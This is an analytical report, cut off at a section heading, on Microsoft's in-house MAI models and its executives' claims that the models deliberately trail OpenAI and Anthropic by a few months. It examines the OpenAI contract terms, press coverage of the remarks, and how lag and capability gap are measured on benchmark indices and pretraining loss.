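# Microsoft's strategy of following the leading AI labs by about six months

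## Microsoft as builder, buyer and seller of AI models

Microsoft builds artificial intelligence models, buys them from other companies and sells them to its customers. Its in-house models are called MAI, after Microsoft AI, the division that makes them. In late November 2026, shortly after the division released seven new models, news reports described Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as willing to let those models trail the best in the world by three to six months, so long as they needed only a small share of the computing power. How sensible that is depends largely on what else Microsoft can draw on, and its licence to the models of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives it a lot to draw on through 2032.

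### Models, tokens and the frontier

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or sound and produces text, images or sound. Its output depends on its parameters, usually billions of numbers, which are set during training. To train a language model, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each error. In later stages, the developer rewards the model for solving problems or completing tasks, a method called reinforcement learning.

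Text goes into a model as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Developers who use someone else's model over the internet typically pay a price per million tokens.

Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, but pays for inference on every request. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two calculations for each parameter the model uses. Many models use only some of their parameters on any given token, so developers quote the number of "active" parameters. Microsoft has released models with 35 billion and 5 billion active parameters, which need about 70 billion and 10 billion calculations per token, respectively. The smaller model therefore costs about a seventh as much to run per token, though not necessarily per finished piece of work.

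A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given date, so a model can lose that status when others surpass it. Even the best transcription model is not a frontier model in this sense because it is not general, and most MAI models are similarly specialised. The companies that train frontier models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the frontier labs. Microsoft's marketing uses "frontier" much more loosely, including for customised models that do one company's work well.

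### Three roles

For most of the time since ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft has mattered in AI mainly as a buyer of models. *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The AI Economy, describes Microsoft's Copilot assistants as running on OpenAI's GPT models and calls this a structural dependency. Anthropic also supplies models to Microsoft. The analyst Ben Thompson interviewed Nadella that month, and 卜 published a Chinese translation, *微软CEO深度访谈*. Thompson added a note that he could find no documentation for running Copilot Cowork, one of Microsoft's agent products, on anything except Anthropic's models.

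Microsoft sells AI models through Azure, its cloud business, which rents out computing power and software. Azure includes Foundry, which *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) describes as a platform where organisations test and deploy AI applications and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves). Customers can use OpenAI's models through Azure, and Microsoft also offers its MAI models on Foundry, so it can earn money from customers who have no interest in MAI.

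The third role, building, competes with the other two for chips. In the Thompson interview, Nadella said Microsoft has to divide its scarce computing capacity among cloud customers, its own applications, and internal research. He said the company had turned down easy money by declining to sell raw computing power to many new AI labs. A bigger training run for MAI uses capacity that Microsoft could otherwise sell, which is one reason the amount of computing a model needs matters so much to the company.

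### The OpenAI contracts, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began on 22 July 2019, when Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment. The two companies would build supercomputing systems together in Azure, OpenAI would move its services there, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for bringing new technology to market. OpenAI (2019) added that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider. Both companies said the aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks.

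At some point the contract also began to restrict what Microsoft could build itself. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that it barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train, measured in computing power. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told them, "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation." The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, gives 2030 as the ban's end date. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban, on building AGI with OpenAI's research. It also describes a second clause, which let OpenAI's board alone declare that AGI had arrived, after which Microsoft risked losing access to any later models.

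Microsoft therefore trails the frontier partly because of contractual limits. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) notes that the company kept developing smaller language models and algorithms for images and voice in those years. But it was not free to train a very large general model and see how close to the frontier it could get.

OpenAI loosened the arrangement first. Microsoft lost its position as exclusive cloud provider when OpenAI unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom*. In September 2025 the companies signed a non-binding memorandum on new terms, and on 28 October they announced a definitive agreement. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) published essentially the same text, which leaves little room for dispute about the terms.

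For Microsoft as a builder, the key line was that it "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties." But if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, a limit on computing power would still apply to the resulting models. The companies described that limit as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so it was unlikely to constrain Microsoft soon. On a plain reading, it would not apply to a model that Microsoft trained without OpenAI's intellectual property.

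The same agreement ended OpenAI's sole control over declaring AGI by requiring an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. It extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Microsoft kept exclusive rights for the time being and a stake of roughly 27 percent, which the companies valued at about $135 billion. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

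Exclusivity lasted six more months, until 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment that made its licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI still pays Microsoft one, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. The Decoder, citing The Information, had earlier put OpenAI's rate at 20 percent. The amendment did not change the percentage but capped the total. Microsoft's shares fell about 3 percent on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

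| What Microsoft holds | Terms | Until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Non-exclusive since April 2026 | Through 2032 |
| Rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | October 2025 terms, which the April announcement does not mention | 2030, or sooner if the panel verifies AGI |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Unchanged percentage, capped total | Through 2030 |
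| First release of OpenAI products on Azure | Unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them | No date announced |
| Shares in OpenAI | About 27 percent, kept in April 2026 | No end date |

Under the October text, Microsoft's research rights cover the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models, including models that OpenAI builds only for internal use. A company following a leader would ordinarily have to guess at these methods. The expiry of the research rights would limit Microsoft less than it might seem, because they don't include model architecture, trained parameters, or the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft keeps its rights to all of those. It is unclear whether the April amendment changed the research terms, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it did.

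Nadella has been fairly open about using this access. He told Thompson that Microsoft has two frontiers, its own and OpenAI's. Microsoft avoids distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in its MAI line, but he said that some of the performance gains elsewhere came from applying a form of it to OpenAI's technology. When Thompson remarked that the access would eventually expire, Nadella answered that Microsoft had five years left. The contract provides slightly longer than that, at least for models and products.

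### The MAI programme

Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 from Inflection, a start-up he had co-founded, to lead a new consumer AI unit. Karén Simonyan and several other researchers came as part of the same deal. On 6 November 2025, nine days after the October agreement, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, with Suleyman as its head and Simonyan as chief scientist. Here, "superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds human performance, and "humanist" means that the systems stay under human control and tend to focus on particular fields, such as medicine, instead of acting as unlimited general agents.

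Suleyman set a cautious timetable for these ambitious aims. He told Axios it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced frontier models. He told Goldman and Kahn that the "self-sufficiency effort" was about a year old and that Microsoft would need several years to be fully on the path to the absolute frontier.

The first large release came on 2 June 2026 at Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers. Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, announced seven models, a count that works only if the smaller "Flash" variants have places of their own, as they do in the list in Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place*:

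- MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through intermediate steps before it answers. It has 35 billion active parameters.
- MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small coding model with 5 billion active parameters, made for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant.
- MAI-Image-2.5 and MAI-Image-2.5-Flash, which create and edit images.
- MAI-Transcribe-1.5, which turns speech into text in 43 languages.
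- MAI-Voice-2 and MAI-Voice-2-Flash, which generate speech. Suleyman listed the Flash version as "coming soon".

MAI-Thinking-1 mattered most for judging how close Microsoft was to the frontier, because it was the company's first reasoning model and the only general-purpose model of the seven. Microsoft (2026) called it "mid-sized" and reported that independent raters preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a blind test and that it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering benchmark. These are the company's own figures. Suleyman claimed only that the model was among the strongest of its size.

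He put at least as much weight on how Microsoft had made the models. He wrote that it had trained them from scratch on licensed data, without distilling from other labs, and had designed them together with its own Maia 200 chip. Microsoft would sell them through Foundry and outside platforms such as OpenRouter, and developers would be able to adjust the parameters themselves for the first time. The "hill-climbing machine" of the title is the organisation this work is supposed to produce, one that improves its models each cycle with more computing power, better data and better tests. Microsoft also offered customers a version of the same process, Frontier Tuning, which uses reinforcement learning to fit an MAI model to a company's own work.

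Smaller steps followed over the summer and autumn. In July, Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) described how the team had further trained MAI-Code-1-Flash, already adapted to GitHub Copilot, to work in Excel. On 1 October the division announced its first streaming transcription model.

The second set of seven came on 17 November 2026 at Ignite, Microsoft's conference for business technology customers. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) sold them largely on cost. Six of them are reasonably easy to identify from the announcement, the division's catalogue and the press coverage:

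- MAI-Code-2 handles demanding programming work in which the model acts as an agent.
- MAI-Code-2-Flash does everyday coding in high volume.
- MAI-Cyber-2-Flash is a security agent for defending whole codebases.
- MAI-Image-2.7 generates images from text.
- MAI-Realtime-1 holds spoken conversations, taking speech in and giving speech back.
- MAI-Transcribe-2 turns audio into written transcripts. It is the least certain of the six: The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026) includes transcription among the fields the launch covered, and this is the transcription model in Microsoft's catalogue.

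Sources disagree about the seventh model. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) counts Decision 1.1, which makes quick choices inside software, such as how to classify a request or where to send it. Dotson treats it as a separate Microsoft product and reports that the company built it on Google's Gemma 4. If that is right, Decision 1.1 would be an odd fit for a family whose selling point is that Microsoft trained the models from scratch.

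None of the six is a new general reasoning model. After Ignite the division's catalogue still listed MAI-Thinking-1, from June, under that heading.

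## What Microsoft has said about staying behind

Microsoft's executives have talked about trailing the leading AI labs since at least April 2025, a year and a half before Nadella's remark drew attention. Their main reason has always been cost, but they have described the lag differently over time. Suleyman first described it as useful in itself, then said that Microsoft had to be able to train the most advanced models. Nadella later described the lag as an acceptable drawback.

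### Suleyman's "off-frontier" models

In April 2025 Suleyman told CNBC's Steve Kovach that there were advantages in building models "three or six months behind" the best. OODA Loop's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* quotes him as saying it is "cheaper to give a specific answer once you've waited" for others to go first. He called this "off-frontier" and said, "That's actually our strategy, is to really play a very tight second," because the models take so much capital. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft AI Chief Sees Advantage in Building Models*, he also said that building "the best model in the world first" would be "very, very expensive" and would duplicate work unnecessarily. Windows Central adds that waiting would let Microsoft concentrate on specific uses.

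Suleyman was mostly describing a plan. Windows Central said details of Microsoft's own models were still scarce, and the company released its first reasoning model 14 months later. "Three or six months" therefore can't have measured how a large general MAI model compared with its rivals.

In this version, Microsoft saves money by lagging, because the leaders find out what works and Microsoft can then build something more specific for less. A company that believed this would have a reason not to get too close to the leaders, since it would then have to find out what works itself.

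### Nadella at DealBook

Nadella made his version of the argument in November 2026 at DealBook, a business conference run by the New York Times. Monitor's *Microsoft*, an article of 27 November in a Slovenian computer magazine, paraphrases him in some detail but does not quote him. Nadella reportedly said that Microsoft's models intentionally trail the competition by three to six months because they are much cheaper. He considered this an acceptable compromise as long as Microsoft could create them with 5 to 20 percent of the computing power needed for the most capable models. He said development should be judged by the result per dollar. He added that Copilot could already use Microsoft's own models, ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude.

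Was he talking about the computing power for training the models or for running them? Probably training. Monitor's verb means "create", which fits training better. Monitor also explains at the end that Microsoft trains its models more slowly and therefore more cheaply, so the editors clearly had training in mind. (That explanation is doubtful. Spreading the same training run over more weeks does not reduce the number of calculations.)

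Nadella may instead have been talking about what customers pay to use a model. In its announcement at Ignite, also that November, Microsoft AI used the same two percentages for prices. It claimed that MAI-Code-2 reached 96 percent of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5 percent of the price, and that MAI-Code-2-Flash cost 20 percent as much as Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. The match could easily be a coincidence, since the announcement also gives ratios of less than 2 percent and of about 40 and 65 percent. But the only evidence that Nadella meant training is one verb in a translated paraphrase, so that reading isn't certain.

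A model that took a tenth of the computing power to train does not automatically cost a tenth as much to run, and that difference matters to a buyer. It is also unclear from Monitor's account whether Nadella was counting only the cost of the final training run or also the cost of the many experiments a lab runs before it, some of which fail. Microsoft's share could look quite different depending on which he meant.

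### How "three to six" became "six"

Other journalists retold the remark with different numbers and a different emphasis. The French technology site Clubic covered it a day before Monitor did, in Claessens's *Dans la course à l'IA, Microsoft ne voit aucun inconvénient* (2026). The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 returned to it on 8 December in *不追求最前沿！微软AI负责人：落后顶尖模型三个月是刻意为之* (2026).

| Account | Lag | What Microsoft gains | Microsoft's attitude |
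| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claessens, headline and summary | Six months | Models at a fraction of rivals' prices | Accepts the lag |
| Monitor | Three to six months | Models created with 5 to 20 percent of the computing power | Intends the lag, as an acceptable compromise |
| 财联社 | Three to six months | Efficient use of computing power, and income from OpenAI's models | Considers it a very good position |

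The Clubic headline shortens "three to six" months to "six". Claessens's summary also presents a saving in computing power as a saving in price. Someone who read only that summary would think Nadella was offering customers a discount on older technology, but in Monitor's account he was mainly explaining how much Microsoft was prepared to spend on building models.

财联社 includes a reason that Monitor leaves out, which is that Microsoft also makes money from OpenAI's models under their agreement. This makes Nadella's calm easier to understand, because a start-up with the same lag and no such agreement would lose any customer who found its models too weak.

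Monitor concludes that Microsoft sees no added value in developing better models because they would cost too much. That claim is much stronger than the compromise Monitor attributes to Nadella, and Suleyman said nearly the opposite in December.

The press had presented the same models differently when Microsoft released them. On 18 November, Gerke's *Frontalangriff auf OpenAI und Anthropic* called the launch a frontal attack on the two labs with much cheaper models. The Chinese business outlet Yicai had a headline the same day about Microsoft challenging both labs head-on. By 8 December, Yicai was running an article by 陆 (2026), *微软放弃模型竞速，高管称“追求前沿模型能力需付出极高代价”*, with a headline about Microsoft giving up the model race. The main change in those three weeks was in what Microsoft's executives were saying about the lag.

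### Suleyman's new estimate

On 7 December Suleyman spoke at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference. According to 财联社, he said that Microsoft was about two months behind the frontier, perhaps three, and that it stayed behind deliberately because always being at the very front costs too much. IT之家's *微软承认自家AI稍稍落后于OpenAI、Anthropic顶尖模型* (2026) credits Business Insider with reporting his comments on the lag.

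He argued that scaling is working, meaning that models keep getting better when developers train them with more computing power. He therefore didn't think it was worth putting a lot of Microsoft's computing into experiments aimed at holding a technical lead. He said some of his staff do that work, but it isn't their main focus. Customers can already get the leading models through Microsoft, so he saw no need to insist on having the most advanced models in-house. All of this concerns the cost of developing models, which makes it somewhat more likely that Nadella's percentages were also about training.

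Suleyman expected AI to match or beat people at many, and possibly most, digital knowledge tasks by 2028 at the latest, a forecast that also appears in Lichtenberg's *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (2026). He also talked about models trained with 1,000 times as much computing power as current ones. 财联社 and 陆 both report that Microsoft intends to train such models. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Chief Says Future Models May Reach 1,000 Times Current Compute* (2026) presents the figure as a forecast about future models, but also reports that Microsoft will keep building larger ones. On either account, it would be misleading to say that Microsoft is abandoning the model race.

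Suleyman's estimate of two or three months is also shorter than Nadella's estimate of three to six. Both men were probably giving rough impressions, though MAI may have caught up somewhat between the two events.

### A description, a price or a target

People who discuss these remarks often conflate three claims: that Microsoft's models are behind, that Microsoft would rather not be behind but accepts it because catching up would be more expensive, and that Microsoft tries to stay that far behind.

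"Three to six months" does not describe the models that customers could buy in late November. MAI-Thinking-1, the only general reasoning model in the MAI catalogue, was almost six months old by then. When it came out in June, Suleyman told the news site Semafor, in *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*, that Microsoft was "neck and neck" with what had been the state of the art a few months before. A customer who chose the model in late November was therefore getting roughly the best performance of early 2026, which was more than six months behind.

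The specialised models don't fit the figure either, but by Microsoft's own numbers they miss it in the other direction. Microsoft AI claimed that MAI-Cyber-2-Flash beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a security benchmark, at less than 2 percent of the cost per task. If that holds up, the model isn't behind on that kind of work. Nadella may also have been counting unreleased models, and there seems to have been at least one. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, reported in October that Suleyman had told staff about a model that outperformed OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power.

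The argument that the lag is a target rests on the executives' choice of words. Suleyman called it "our strategy" in 2025 and deliberate in 2026, and Monitor paraphrased Nadella as calling it intentional. But Microsoft AI opened its Ignite announcement by saying its mission was to build "the very best models in the world". eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes Suleyman telling The Neuron, an AI publication, in June that Microsoft had to be "truly self-sufficient in AI" and able to train its own models "at the absolute frontier". Fourteen months earlier, he had told CNBC nearly the opposite, that Microsoft did not need to do this.

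Some of this conflict goes away on a closer reading. A mission statement is marketing, and the next sentence of the announcement is about customers who want to be able to afford running agents around the clock. Microsoft AI also promised to keep developers and enterprises at the frontier, and Microsoft can do that partly by selling them other companies' models. Suleyman's June remark was about being *able* to train at the frontier. A company might want that ability in case it loses a supplier, yet choose not to use it every time.

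Even so, Microsoft does not behave like a company with a target lag. If it wanted to stay three months behind, getting to within two would be a mistake, but Suleyman mentioned two months without any sign of regret. With that goal, he would also have had little reason to tell his staff about beating an OpenAI model.

Nadella's statement is best read as being about price. As Monitor reports it, he considers the lag acceptable as long as the models take no more than a fifth of the leaders' computing power. Microsoft could want the best models in the world and still decide that they cost too much. Outsiders could in principle check whether the condition is met. If Microsoft was using half as much computing power as the leaders and was still six months behind, the strategy would have failed by Nadella's own standard.

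Microsoft's argument has shifted since 2025. In the CNBC interview, the argument was that lagging saved money because Microsoft could wait for others to find the answers. At DealBook, the lag was more like a side effect of spending less. Catching up would mean giving up the savings under the earlier argument, but under the later one it would have no downside if it cost nothing. Suleyman's December remarks contain some of both, since he objected to the cost of the leaders' experiments but planned to keep making Microsoft's models larger.

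### Choice or constraint

Critics can still doubt that Microsoft chose to be behind. When Suleyman presented "off-frontier" as a strategy in April 2025, the contract with OpenAI still restricted what Microsoft could build. Microsoft could have chosen to be further behind, but it wasn't free to try as hard as it could to take the lead. Suleyman's later complaint to Goldman and Kahn about the cap on model size would make little sense if Microsoft had been holding back only to save money.

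His timetable supports the same conclusion. In November 2025 he had expected frontier models to take a year or two, and a year later Microsoft was, by its own account, a few months behind. A new team on his schedule would have been about that far behind even without a plan to lag. In June, Semafor described Microsoft as "playing catchup" and hurriedly building its own models, chips and harnesses (the software that connects a model to tools and files). Suleyman also sounds like someone trying to close a gap quickly when he says, "We got here in six months".

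Nadella has conceded something similar about the company as a whole. In his June interview with Thompson, he was asked whether relying on OpenAI had left Microsoft asleep. He answered that Microsoft was now competing with people whose names he hadn't heard in 2018. Microsoft was also short of computing power. In January 2026 the shortage left Azure's revenue slightly below expectations, and a much larger training run would have made it worse.

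But the chip shortage can support either side. Microsoft was able to turn new AI labs away, which suggests that it had some freedom over where its chips went. If it had wanted the best model above all else, it could have given research a larger share. OODA Loop made a similar point about 2025, when Microsoft owned many Nvidia AI chips but wasn't using them to develop state-of-the-art models. The contract explains part of that, but presumably not all.

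The best evidence that Microsoft chose to stay behind is that its executives kept defending the strategy after the contract stopped forcing it on the company. More than a year later, Nadella and Suleyman were both still saying that the absolute frontier wasn't worth the money. That reasoning makes particular sense for Microsoft because it already has a licence to OpenAI's models and sells Anthropic's, so spending heavily to match them would partly mean paying twice for the same thing. Suleyman's 2025 point about duplication was therefore reasonable, even though he couldn't have done otherwise at the time.

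Guo Tao, an investor who spoke to 陆, thought that the talk of a deliberate lag had a real basis in cost but was heavily packaged as strategy. He said that catching up at the frontier is hard in any case, and that Microsoft can offer the best models from both labs through Azure. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, had a similar reaction to an essay that Nadella published on 6 December about matching models to tasks, finding it a strong argument but also a "convenient" one for the company that offers Copilot.

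Guo's view seems about right, but the balance between constraint and choice has changed over time. Up to October 2025, Microsoft stayed behind mostly because of the constraint, and calling this a "strategy" overstated how much choice it had. Since then it has been able to choose how quickly to close the gap, and it has chosen not to spend whatever it would take to catch up. It's less clear that it could have caught up by late 2026 if it had chosen otherwise.

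Guo also warned that the choice to stay behind could become a constraint again. If the gap becomes lasting, Microsoft's engineers could fall behind in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and in alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), which would make catching up much harder. The plan for models 1,000 times larger might prevent this by giving those engineers plenty of practice. But the leading labs are scaling up too, so Microsoft could carry out the whole plan and still be two or three months behind.

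## What a lag of six months means

A lag is the time between a leader first reaching some level of capability and a follower matching it. Its length depends on how one measures capability and which models one counts. Press accounts of Nadella's and Suleyman's remarks don't explain how either man measured the lag.

### Lag and gap

Measuring a lag requires a scale that covers models from different years. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is probably the most useful public one. It combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

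Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a convenient example of a follower. It came out on 12 August 2026 and scored 156.15 in the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September. The first model to score that high was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out on 5 February and scored 156.22. Grok 4.6 was 188 days behind, or just over six months.

The capability gap is the difference between the follower's score and the best score on the same date. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in August with 162.48, so the gap was 6.3 points. If the best score rises at a steady rate, the two quantities are linked by a simple formula:

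gap = rate of progress × lag

Small differences in score can change the lag a lot. With a tenth of a point more, Grok 4.6 would have beaten GPT-5.3 Codex, and its lag would have been four weeks shorter, because the next model to score higher than Grok 4.6 came out on 5 March. The scores are far less precise than that. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Grok 4.6 runs from 154.5 to 158.3, and the leaders passed those two levels in December 2025 and March 2026. The true lag could easily have been five to eight months, even before allowing for errors in the leaders' scores.

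The lag also depends on when it is measured. If a follower releases nothing new, its lag grows by a month every month, even if the leaders release nothing either.

### From months to points

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch got this rate by fitting a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release. For models without reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year.

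| Pace of the frontier | Three months | Six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 points a year (models without reasoning) | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| 14 points a year (since September 2024) | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| 28 points a year (if the pace doubles) | 7 points | 14 points |

Seven points is slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out six months apart. Fourteen points is roughly the difference between GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first, and o1, an early reasoning model. Most users would notice a difference of that size.

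Suleyman's two months would equal 2.3 points on the index at the usual pace. That difference is too small for the index to measure reliably, since Epoch's interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is more than six points wide.

The pace may already be faster than 14 points a year. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, gives the top score as 174. That is the score of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*). Epoch's trend line predicted 168 for that week, with a 90 percent interval from about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 scored at the top of the expected range.

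The top score rose 11.5 points from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, a rate of almost 28 points a year. But the two scores come from different versions of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points, while Epoch's newsletter of 11 November lists it at 169. If Fable 5's score moved up by the same three points, the rate would be about 20 points a year. In any case, two models are too few to establish a new trend.

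There is some other evidence for a faster pace, at least at Anthropic. dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, cites a trend of 29 points a year on a chart of Anthropic's models. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the same forum, argues that OpenAI sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic did the same in late 2025. On this account, the 14-point trend mostly reflected OpenAI's progress, and Anthropic has since taken the lead. A follower's gap could then grow faster than the old trend implies, even if each lab sped up only once.

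The choice of test matters too. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in three of the four measures of capability it examined. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at work under those conditions.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. On work like that, a buyer might lose little by using a model six months behind, because the leading models aren't good enough either.

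### Where Microsoft's general model would stand

No MAI model appears in Epoch's data of 1 September, although MAI-Thinking-1 had been out for three months. The Microsoft models on the list belong to the older Phi family, and the best of them, Phi-4, scored 131 in December 2024. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports another independent test, with 206 tasks from 11 fields. Its headline findings cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Chinese models, but not MAI models.

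Microsoft's claim that MAI-Thinking-1 matched Claude Opus 4.6 in software engineering still allows a rough estimate. Opus 4.6 has an ECI score of 155, and MAI-Thinking-1 would have the same score if it were equally good at everything else. The first model to reach 155 was GPT-5.2 Pro, on 11 December 2025. When Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 on 2 June, it would therefore have been a little under six months behind, which is the top of Nadella's range.

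By the time Nadella spoke in late November, the same model would have been more than 11 months behind. Its gap in points would have grown even faster, from about 7 in June to about 19, though the change in the index may explain some of that increase.

This is probably generous to Microsoft, because matching a rival on one benchmark doesn't mean matching it everywhere. If MAI-Thinking-1's true level were closer to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has 152 points, the lag at release would have been more than six months.

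### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

If the leaders speed up, a follower can stay six months behind while the difference in capability gets much larger. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 on its models' pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, illustrate this most clearly.

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. Pretraining loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

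In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's measurements of loss for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. METR fitted two straight lines to the results, with the slope changing in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. METR left a further, unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

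A follower that is always six months behind on this measure would have had a loss 0.011 higher than the leader's before the break and 0.078 higher by August 2026. In terms of probability, the leader's advantage on a typical correct token would have grown from about 1 percent to about 8 percent. To keep the difference in loss at 0.011, the follower would have had to cut its lag to less than four weeks.

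Two findings weigh against applying the factor of seven directly to Microsoft. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. METR also found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index.

In a note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that the mismatch arises because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer. Improving this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. METR says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

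Loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A follower could therefore match a leader's loss and still be more than a year behind in capability.

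The break may also be less significant than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and collected two years of research gains at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly a one-off recovery, and a follower's gap would stop growing once the recovery ended. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, which fits this explanation fairly well.

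Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

Microsoft's position would be hard to check this way even if the company published its own loss. Labs divide text into tokens differently, and loss is an average per token, so the same number can mean different things at two companies. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist lists comparison across labs among the measure's problems. It adds that a developer could game the measure.

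These objections don't affect the general point, which follows from arithmetic. A shorter lag brings customers no closer to the best models if the frontier speeds up enough to offset it. Suleyman's December estimate of two or three months is shorter than Nadella's three to six, but if the frontier were moving at 28 points a year, it would mean a gap of about 5 to 7 points, the same as four to six months at the old pace.

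### Models the labs have not released

These are all release dates, and the leading labs have better models before they release them. Microsoft must therefore be further behind what OpenAI or Anthropic can do internally than behind what they sell.

It is difficult to say how much longer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. dprkay examined the chart METR published and found two unreleased models that differ from public models of the same date by 1.6 to 1.7 points. That is three weeks of progress at 29 points a year, or about six weeks at 14. The unreleased models may be other versions of the public ones, so the difference is weak evidence of what Anthropic will release next. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model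 clearly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest public model.

If Nadella was counting an unreleased MAI model, he should have compared it with the leaders' unreleased models. Comparing it with models already on sale would make the lag look shorter than it is.

### The models Microsoft chose for comparison

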